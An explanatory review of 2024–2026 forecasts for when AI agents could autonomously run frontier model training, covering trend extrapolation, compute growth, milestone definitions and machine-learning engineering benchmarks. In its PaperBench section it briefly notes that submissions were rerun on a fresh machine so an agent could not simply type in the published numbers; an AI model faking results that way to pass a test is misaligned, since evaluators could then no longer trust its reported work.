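# Forecasting when AI agents could run frontier training on their own: trend extrapolations, 2024–2026

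## What the forecasts date and how an extrapolation works

Building a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, takes an AI company months, a skilled technical staff and often tens of thousands of specialised chips. Since 2024, several groups have tried to forecast when AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, could do this work on their own. Most pick a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power behind each new model or the length of the tasks that agents complete, and extend the trend until it reaches a level that looks sufficient for the work.

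No published extrapolation gives a date for autonomous frontier training, in which AI agents plan, launch, monitor and repair the training of a leading-edge model and no human does essential work. The closest forecast is in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), where Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He based that figure on many test results rather than a single trend. He also thought this might happen later for frontier models than for smaller ones, because frontier models cost far more and require the work of so many people. The extrapolations date other milestones, and how relevant they are to a training run depends on which of its jobs those milestones cover.

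### The jobs in a training run

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these jobs in unusual detail. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team gathered web text, code and scientific literature, generated about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of synthetic text, and wrote the training software. Pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, uses most of the computing power, so the team made its main choices beforehand using small-scale experiments. It fitted a rule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) across several model sizes and chose the mix of data by predicting the full-size model's test scores.

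The team then trained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, followed by another 1.9 trillion that were chosen more carefully. In post-training, they used trial and error to make five specialist versions for search, tool use and other domains, merged them into one model, and fixed the weaknesses they found in testing.

Hardware fails often in full-scale training runs. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,384 chips for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a much smaller cluster of 504 chips, also treats failures every few hours as a basic feature of large runs.

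Ordinary software already handles most interruptions to training by saving the full training state at intervals and resuming from the last copy. Meta kept its run productive more than 90% of the time this way. But people still step in. *MoFa* (2025) lists necessary human interventions, such as retuning settings and moving resources, among the usual causes of interruption.

Faults that do not stop the run are worse than those that do. ByteDance's recovery system logged 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. It detects the implicit ones by a fivefold jump in the loss (the model's prediction error) or in the size of the updates, by which time the fault has already damaged the training. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a milder case at Hugging Face, where the team restarted the run of a small, 3-billion-parameter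 model after a trillion tokens because of a subtle bug in the code that split the model across chips. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that monitoring large runs relies on rules of thumb and improvised fixes, and they found little data on how well AI helps with it.

The remaining job is deciding what to change next. Small experiments take little computing power, but Hugging Face found that promising small results sometimes failed to carry over to the full run. It also warned that perfect tests of unimportant choices waste as much computing power as sloppy tests of important ones. Intuition is also unreliable. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text.

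In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide AI research along roughly this line, into experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation covers coding, running and monitoring experiments. Selection covers choosing experiments and interpreting the results, which requires a skill called research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate implementation sooner, because code is plentiful as training material and easy to check.

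In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, Greenblatt expected the limit to be something like hours or days. The 90% figure probably matters more for a training run, because one unnoticed error can waste weeks on an entire cluster.

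### The milestones

The AI 2027 scenario of April 2025 depended on a milestone that its forecasters called the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition explicitly excludes thinking up experiments and ranking them. Kokotajlo and Lifland pictured elite human scientists still directing large teams of such agents.

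The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, later switched to a milestone with looser speed and cost requirements. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this milestone, the Automated Coder, as an AI that, working alone, gets as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone more simply as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

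A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to match the best human researchers in research taste. The 2025 definition required the same thirtyfold speed and numbers as the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project dropped that requirement in December 2025, so forecasts made before and after the change are for slightly different milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

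Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead forecast when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development tasks. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the fraction of these tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. If AI does its share in almost no time, research labour speeds up by 1 ÷ (1 − fraction), which is 100 times at 99%.

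The two coding milestones cover the jobs in a training run roughly as follows.

| Job | How a mistake shows | Covered by automated coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Broken text at once, a poor mix only in later scores | The software yes, the choice of mix no |
| Writing and testing code | Failed tests within minutes, apart from silent bugs | Yes |
| Small-scale experiments | A score that may not hold at full size | Running them yes, choosing them no |
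| Launching on tens of thousands of chips | The run stops or crawls | Yes |
| Diagnosing faults and loss spikes | Crashes at once, silent damage late | In part |
| Post-training | Test scores, often within days | Mostly |
| Deciding what to change next | After the next large run | No |

Automated coding could well arrive while people still choose the data mix, judge an odd loss curve and decide whether to restart. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave only a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a Superhuman AI Researcher. If it wasn't, they guessed that human researchers would need about four years to close the gap without AI help. In their simulation, AI help cut this to about four months, so the coding milestone could give little warning of the research one. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and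 Krueger, 2026), 17 of 25 researchers described a similar path from coding help through research sub-tasks to the full research cycle.

A Superhuman AI Researcher could run frontier training autonomously. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so no research or engineering job in the table would still need a person. None of these definitions cover the technicians who replace failed hardware or the executives who approve the spending. Kwa's 99% does not imply the same autonomy, because the last 1% could include essential human work, such as deciding to halt a failing run.

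Autonomous training might also come before a Superhuman AI Researcher. Clark argues that the field mostly advances when people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it, which takes little original insight. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, but they would be repeating a known recipe. Training a frontier model means committing months of computing to changes that nobody has tried at that scale, and it is unclear how much research taste this takes. The best guess is that autonomous frontier training falls between the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher.

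### From a trend to a date

An extrapolation needs a present level, a growth rate and a threshold. If the quantity doubles at a constant pace, then

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present level)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to go: an eightfold gap is three doublings, a thousandfold gap about ten.

Lifland and Jurkovic supply numbers to try it on. Their quantity is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. In March 2025 they put the present level at 15 minutes with 80% success, and the doubling time at 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central guess for the horizon of a superhuman coder was a month and a half of work, or about 250 hours. That is 1,000 times the present level, so ten doublings, 45 months, and a date at the end of 2028. Lifland's central guess was ten working years,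 which adds a little over six doublings and moves the date to spring 2031. (Their published model gave earlier dates, since it also allowed growth to speed up.)

If the true present level was half the estimate, the trend needs one extra doubling, which delays the date by 4.5 months however far away the threshold is. If the true doubling time was 9 months, the top of the range they thought likely, each of the ten doublings takes twice as long and the date is delayed by 45 months. The present level would have to be overestimated about a thousandfold to cause the same delay. With only two doublings left, the same error in the growth rate would delay the date by nine months.

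An error in the threshold shifts the forecast date just as an error in the present level does, but thresholds are much harder to estimate. Lifland's range ran from one month to 1,200 years, which spans about five years of calendar time even after taking the logarithm. Revisions to these inputs explain much of the change in published dates. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one. The AI Futures Project reported that these changes, together with new model results, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. By the simple formula, the lower threshold alone moves the date about six months earlier.

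The doubling time may not stay constant. Under superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. METR notes that changing the setting for superexponential growth in the AI Futures Model can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Many of the models extend the trend over effective compute rather than directly over calendar time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, which gives the compute that older methods would have needed for the same result. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year around January 2026, which makes effective compute grow 13-fold a year. With this approach, a chip shortage or a speed-up from AI doing research changes the forecast date through its effect on compute or algorithms. However, nobody can observe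 effective compute directly. Defining "the same result" requires some test of capability, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also doubt that a single figure for training compute still captures what makes a model capable. In the same post, they extrapolate revenue and uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up people's work.

### Medians, intervals and conditions

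Forecasters usually give each input a range of values, draw thousands of combinations at random and calculate a date for each draw. Half the draws give a date before the median, and the 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth. Many forecasters then use their own judgment to adjust the result for whatever the model omits, and call this their all-things-considered view. In April 2025, Lifland's all-things-considered forecast for the superhuman coder had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050.

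The lopsided shape is typical because there is a limit to how soon a milestone can come, but it can slip by decades. This also makes the median later than the most likely year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the *AI 2027* scenario around the year they thought most likely, and later added a note explaining that their medians were somewhat later.

Most of these dates are also conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe, no major supply disruption and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project admitted that the documents for their later forecasts had implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Since then, they have assumed in their forecasts that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

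The chance of reaching a milestone by a given date can be much lower than the chance of reaching it if nobody slows down. To use invented numbers, if a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays it past that date, its overall chance of arriving by then is 45%. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, on the condition that there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post, they urged the industry to pause or pace its work. If companies take that advice and the milestone does not arrive in 2027, the forecast will not have been wrong, because its condition will not have been met.

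## Projections from compute growth, 2024

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He made the case in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, mainly by extrapolating the growth in effective compute. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, which together made effective compute grow about tenfold a year.

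Aschenbrenner started with the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. (FLOP are floating-point operations, the multiplications and additions that chips perform.) GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as many, and he credited better algorithms with a further gain of 10 to 100 times. He then estimated the gains from compute and algorithms through the end of 2027.

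| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |

Since GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been a huge jump in ability, he expected another jump of about that size. But his yearly rates give four orders of magnitude over four years, not five. His best guess for algorithms was two orders of magnitude, so reaching five requires three from compute. That would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he thought plausible, while he thought one costing tens of billions was very likely. At his rates, the missing order of magnitude would take about another year.

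The algorithmic part of the sum has weaker support. Efficiency in image recognition had improved by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021, and the trend for language models looked similar, with wider error bars. By 2024 the leading companies no longer published their methods, so Aschenbrenner had to rely on clues such as prices. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had, despite being far better.

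Leopold Aschenbrenner left a third kind of progress out of the sum because he couldn't put it on the same scale. He called it "unhobbling", meaning fixes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step or using software tools. On METR's agent tasks, such fixes had raised the success rate of the same underlying GPT-4 model from 5% to nearly 40%. He expected the largest gain from letting models think for longer. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would correspond to months. In the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more thinking could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, four more orders of magnitude of thinking would be worth about three of training compute, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

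Aschenbrenner described an agent that would join a company like a new remote employee and work alone for weeks. His threshold was an AI that could fully do his job or his friends' jobs, including AI research. This is a little lower than the threshold for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to match the best researchers in the world, but it covers choosing experiments as well as coding them. An AI that met it could probably run frontier training autonomously.

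### Whether compute could keep growing

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tested the compute part of this argument two months later in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024). It found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner's rate. To find what would stop this growth first, it estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030.

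| Constraint | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits how many training steps fit in a run of fixed duration, because each step has to pass through the model's layers in sequence. Processing more data in parallel helps only up to a point.

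In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first constraint. Its power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed about 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but better chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, lower-precision arithmetic by two and a longer run by three. Together these are a 24-fold reduction, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. A later study by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI put the figure at 4 to 16 gigawatts. The 2024 study left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

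Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The recent trend is uncertain because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For 2026 there are only outside guesses. Vladimir Nesov (2026), in the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, got the same number for the earlier Mythos model by assuming 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% of their peak speed.

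If that guess is right, compute for the largest training runs grew about 60-fold from GPT-4 to mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The growth rate is about 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, just above Aschenbrenner's. With fivefold growth a year, the largest run in mid-2026 would have used about three times as much compute.

The companies' total computing power has grown just as fast. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though about half of its computing power in 2025 went to serving users. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending has grown fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

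This growth probably can't last into the 2030s. The computing power of newly sold chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the leading companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You calculates that if two companies hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

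Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but this source of growth will also end. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and frontier models would reach that limit around 2027. Construction time is less of a constraint than it appeared. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cited Meta's Hyperion data centre, then due in late 2029 or 2030, as an example of how long the largest sites take to build. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest site.

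Nesov expects training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, only about a year behind what Epoch AI thought feasible. He is more pessimistic about data, and expects the 2031 model to have a fifteenth of the training text it could use. Compute growth therefore looks fairly safe through 2027 but likely to slow soon afterwards. Forecasters have since estimated how much this slowdown would slow the growth in the length of tasks that agents complete.

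### From compute to a human researcher

Aschenbrenner set his threshold, the effective compute needed to match a human AI researcher, by comparing models with schoolchildren. In his comparison, GPT-2 was roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump of the same size should lead to models that outperform PhDs and the best experts. He called the comparison flawed, but offered no other basis for linking five orders of magnitude of effective compute to a researcher's ability.

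A model with very uneven abilities has no single school age, because the answer depends on which abilities are compared. In Aschenbrenner's own evidence, GPT-4 beat most high-schoolers on their exams, but it solved only about 2% of the real software problems in a test called SWE-bench and failed to stay on track in long tasks that a teenager could manage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, describes a later attempt to score AI against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe gaps in areas such as long-term memory.

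Aschenbrenner replied that the raw intelligence was mostly there and that unhobbling would fill the gaps. His argument has held up better than many critics expected, but it makes the comparison hard to test, because any failure can count as one more thing to unhobble. Which gaps remain also matters. A researcher in charge of a training run needs to remember what happened weeks ago and notice when a result looks wrong, and exam scores are poor evidence of either ability.

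A deeper objection is that there is no natural way to convert compute into human skill. Aschenbrenner pointed out that benchmark scores improve smoothly with scale, as prediction error does. OpenAI had shown this for coding problems over a millionfold range of compute. However, a smooth curve shows only how fast a score rises. Someone still has to decide which score matches a researcher's skill, and the three school-age comparisons all lie below that level.

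Earlier forecasters had tried to estimate the threshold from biology. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra compared training compute with estimates of the human brain's computing capacity and estimated a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues object that those brain estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and that the step from brain-sized compute to human-level ability is "assumed rather than demonstrated". The same criticism applies to the school comparison, which is based on even less measurement.

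The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't closely determine its ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some of them suspected that xAI's algorithms were behind. Effective compute should include this difference, but outsiders can only infer it from test results. Epoch AI also used benchmark scores to estimate the raw training compute of several models whose makers disclosed too little, with a typical error of about a factor of two. Those estimates can't be used to check whether compute predicts scores.

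Aschenbrenner's best defence is that the threshold doesn't need to be precise while growth is this fast. He expected about five orders of magnitude in four years, compared with at most 1.5 per decade from Moore's law, the long-run improvement in ordinary chips. If matching a human researcher takes eight orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 instead of five, the date moves back by less than two and a half years. He acknowledged that this holds only while the boom lasts. Once companies can't raise spending much further, each order of magnitude takes far longer, and narrowly missing the threshold before then could delay the milestone by many years.

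### The projection in late 2026

The compute forecast has held up well. If the guesses for Mythos 5 are right, training compute had grown by about 1.8 orders of magnitude by mid-2026. Algorithmic progress would add 1.6 orders over the same period at Aschenbrenner's rate, or about 2.3 at the fivefold yearly growth that Kwa assumed. The total is then 3.4 to 4.1 orders above GPT-4, and at the same rates it would reach five sometime between early and late 2027. This is roughly on schedule, but about half of the total is algorithmic progress, which nobody outside the companies can verify.

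A shortage of data, the risk Aschenbrenner took most seriously, has not stalled progress either. His prediction about unhobbling has probably held up best. In September 2024, three months after his essay, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason this way. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match, so a forecast based on compute alone would have missed the change. This is further evidence against any fixed relationship between compute and ability.

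The prediction that each new generation would be a much larger model has been less accurate. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used only about three times GPT-4's compute, was a disappointment, and GPT-5 broke the earlier pattern of roughly 100 times more compute per generation. Companies put more of their effort into reasoning and into small experiments that make training more efficient.

The automated researcher has not arrived, but Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year away. His date no longer looks extreme because it is close to the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who rely on different evidence. That agreement does little to support his threshold, since the date could be right even if the threshold is wrong.

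The growth in compute also makes frontier training harder to automate. The 300 megawatts assumed for Mythos would power about 200,000 chips of the type Meta used for Llama 3. At the same failure rate per chip, interruptions would come about every 15 minutes instead of every three hours. Better hardware and recovery software will offset much of this increase, but agents would still take over a larger and more fragile operation than people ran in 2024.

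## Machine-learning engineering tests as a basis for dates, 2024–2025

Forecasts based on compute lack a measured link between the size of a training run and a researcher's skill. Between October 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI and METR published three tests that measure part of that skill directly. Each gives AI agents machine-learning work that skilled people have also attempted, so forecasters could extend the trend in scores instead of the trend in compute.

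### Three tests of engineering work

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's first test, uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where engineers compete to train the most accurate model on a dataset. An agent gets 24 hours and one graphics chip for each contest. Its score is the share of contests in which it would have won at least a bronze medal, which requires a top 10% finish when over 1,000 teams compete. The best agent combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keeps it working. It won medals in 16.9% of contests, or 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each.

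The agents did well on problems that standard methods could solve, but they struggled to debug their code and recover from mistakes. They rarely accounted for how long their code would take to run, and some overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended their runs early. GPT-4o won about as many medals with no GPU as with one or two, so it was making little use of the GPUs.

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, is closer to the daily work of an AI company. It has seven tasks, such as writing training scripts and making code run faster, and METR had human experts attempt them too, for up to eight hours. The tasks measure different things, so METR converts each result to a common scale:

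normalised score = (final result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

The shared starting code scores 0, a strong reference solution scores 1, and an agent that beats the reference scores above 1. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a newer engineering test with a similar scale, warns that such scores are not percentages of human ability. Half of the possible improvement might take an hour on one task and a week on another.

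According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, more than five times the score in four times the time. Agents gained less from extra time. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that they outscored the experts with a two-hour budget but fell behind with eight hours.

Agents could partly make up for this by trying a task several times and keeping the best result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a score of about 0.6 this way on five of the seven tasks in early 2025. But this only works when attempts are cheap and a score shows which one is best, and a company can't repeat a full-size training run ten times to pick the best model.

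*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) tested agents on a longer kind of task, replicating 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The OpenAI team worked with the papers' authors to break each replication into small requirements, 8,316 in all. Some requirements cover only whether the code is correct, while others cover whether it runs or whether the results match the paper. The team reran each submission on a fresh machine so that an agent could not simply type in the published numbers, and an AI judge graded it.

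Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 21.0%. The scripts that agents submitted ran for an average of 5.5 minutes of the 12 hours allowed, so few agents can have attempted the larger experiments. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. It led at first, but its score was mostly flat after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

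The scaffold affected scores almost as much as the model did. When Starace and colleagues used a scaffold that stopped agents from finishing early, o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%. A trend fitted to such scores combines gains from better models and better scaffolds, which may not improve at the same rate.

### From scores to a date

Training compute can keep growing for as long as someone pays for it, but most test scores have a maximum. A straight line through them would eventually pass 100%. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest at half the maximum and slowly again near the top:

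score = maximum ÷ (1 + e^−(ax + b))

Here a sets how steep the curve is and b sets where it rises. x can be the date, the logarithm of training compute, or an index of general ability such as the ECI. If x is an index, the forecaster also needs a trend for how the index grows over time. The forecast date is when the curve crosses a chosen score.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of this method. Two predicted scores directly, one from release dates and the other from training compute. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability and then used it to predict the score. That measure was either Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, or a composite of scores on other benchmarks. These four versions used a straight line fitted to the best models for the first step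 and an S-curve fitted to all models for the second.

The six methods were then tested on 38 existing models and six benchmarks. Each method was fitted to older models and used to predict the scores of newer ones. Predicting the composite from release date, and then the score from the composite, worked best, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Using Elo in place of the composite gave an error of 9.5 points. The direct methods were off by about 12 points, and predicting Elo from compute, and then the score from Elo, was off by about 20.

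In both kinds of two-step method, release date predicted scores better than compute did, probably because release date also reflects better algorithms, which raw compute leaves out. However, some of the test periods were only two months long, so the back-test gives little support for forecasts a year or more ahead.

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo, because both are public for nearly all leading models. Besides RE-Bench, they forecast performance on SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of real software problems, and Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They made separate forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold and agents with the best scaffolds available.

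| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best scaffolds | 87% | 90% in March 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | 90% in January 2028 |
| Cybench, best scaffolds | 66% | 90% in December 2026 |
| Cybench, simple scaffold | 55% | 90% in June 2027 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1 in December 2026 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffolds was quite accurate. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scored 87.6% (Digital Applied, 2026), so models reached the predicted level at most about three months late. The two best models had passed 93% by June, so the forecast date for 90% was also off by at most three months.

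But the forecast based on the simple scaffold put the 90% mark almost two years later. Both forecasts used model release dates and the same kind of curve, and only the scores differed. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that both might be too slow, because nearly all their data predated reasoning models. Anyone using the method in February 2025 would have had to choose between the two dates without knowing how much reasoning would help.

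RE-Bench is harder to check. METR later turned its scores into passes and failures, where a pass means matching the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) adds that these people could use AI tools, which may have raised the score needed to pass. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists pass rates from METR's published runs of less than 40% for GPT-5 (August 2025), 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

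A 97% pass rate suggests that the forecast of 0.73 for early 2026 was too low, or at best about right. Lifland and Jurkovic had already called the forecast too conservative in April 2025. The pass rate doesn't show that agents had reached the reference score of 1, since the median eight-hour human score was 0.66.

RE-Bench results can look very different when judged against another threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro beat earlier Gemini models on RE-Bench but remained substantially below the level that would trigger an alert under Google's safety rules. One of the two tasks on which it improved most was a scaling-law experiment. Lifland and Jurkovic had excluded that task because a model can succeed at it by luck if it tries often enough.

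Agents also went very quickly from failing most of the time with GPT-5 to nearly always passing with Claude Opus 4.6. The ECI rose by only 5.6 points between the two models, according to Epoch AI, or about five months of growth at the recent rate. Pass-or-fail scoring makes the jump look steeper than it was, but the test was still informative only for a short time, since forecasters had to guess the shape of the curve beforehand and had little left to predict once agents nearly always passed.

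### The guessed maximum

RE-Bench has no obvious maximum score, since a better solution is always possible. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum of 1.67, the average of the test designers' estimates for the individual tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic, who used RE-Bench as a starting point for the AI 2027 forecast, assumed a maximum of about 2.0 and asked when agents would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human.

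The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that this maximum was a guess. When titotal let the curve-fitting software choose the maximum, the resulting curve had agents' RE-Bench scores already close to it. This can't be right, because the reference solutions score 1 and agents were well below that, but it shows how little the data constrained the maximum. Until growth starts to slow, an S-curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, so a curve with twice the maximum can pass through nearly the same points.

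Lifland and Jurkovic had anticipated this worry and found that changing the curve's maximum by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. But titotal pointed out that they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target of 1.5. With a maximum of 1.4, the curve would never reach the target.

A hypothetical example shows when the guess matters. Suppose a score rose from 0.2 to 0.6 over the past year, and a forecaster fits an S-curve through those two points.

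| Assumed maximum | Months until the score reaches 1.0 | Months until it reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | Never |
| 1.55 | 9 | 32 |
| 1.67 | 8 | 23 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 17 |

Changing the assumed maximum hardly moves the date for a score of 1.0, but the date for 1.5 depends almost entirely on it. titotal's objection is therefore strong against forecasts of when a test will be saturated and much weaker against forecasts of a middling score, such as Pimpale and colleagues' date for a score of 1 on RE-Bench. A bigger problem with their forecast was that it used scores from only eight models, and its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

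A test scored in percent does not avoid the problem, because 100% may be out of reach. MLE-bench has 75 Kaggle contests, and only nine people have ever won medals in that many. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to get full marks on PaperBench, since it is often incomplete or has bugs. In OWE-Bench, some maximum scores are exact answers, but others are engineering estimates or the best known result plus a margin.

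### Post-training as a test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a test of one complete job from a training run. An agent gets a small model that has only been through pre-training, a benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. It gets no training data or starter code, and has to find data, choose a method, train the model and hand in the result. The full test combines four small models with seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, science, tool use, writing and health advice.

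A frontier training run has to be launched, monitored and repaired, and Claude Opus 4.5 did this on a tiny scale when it trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write code. It started with about 200,000 examples, but training hit a time limit after almost six hours with 38% of the work done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, then found that the finished model would not load because a configuration file was missing. It downloaded the file and used the remaining time for another round of training. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%.

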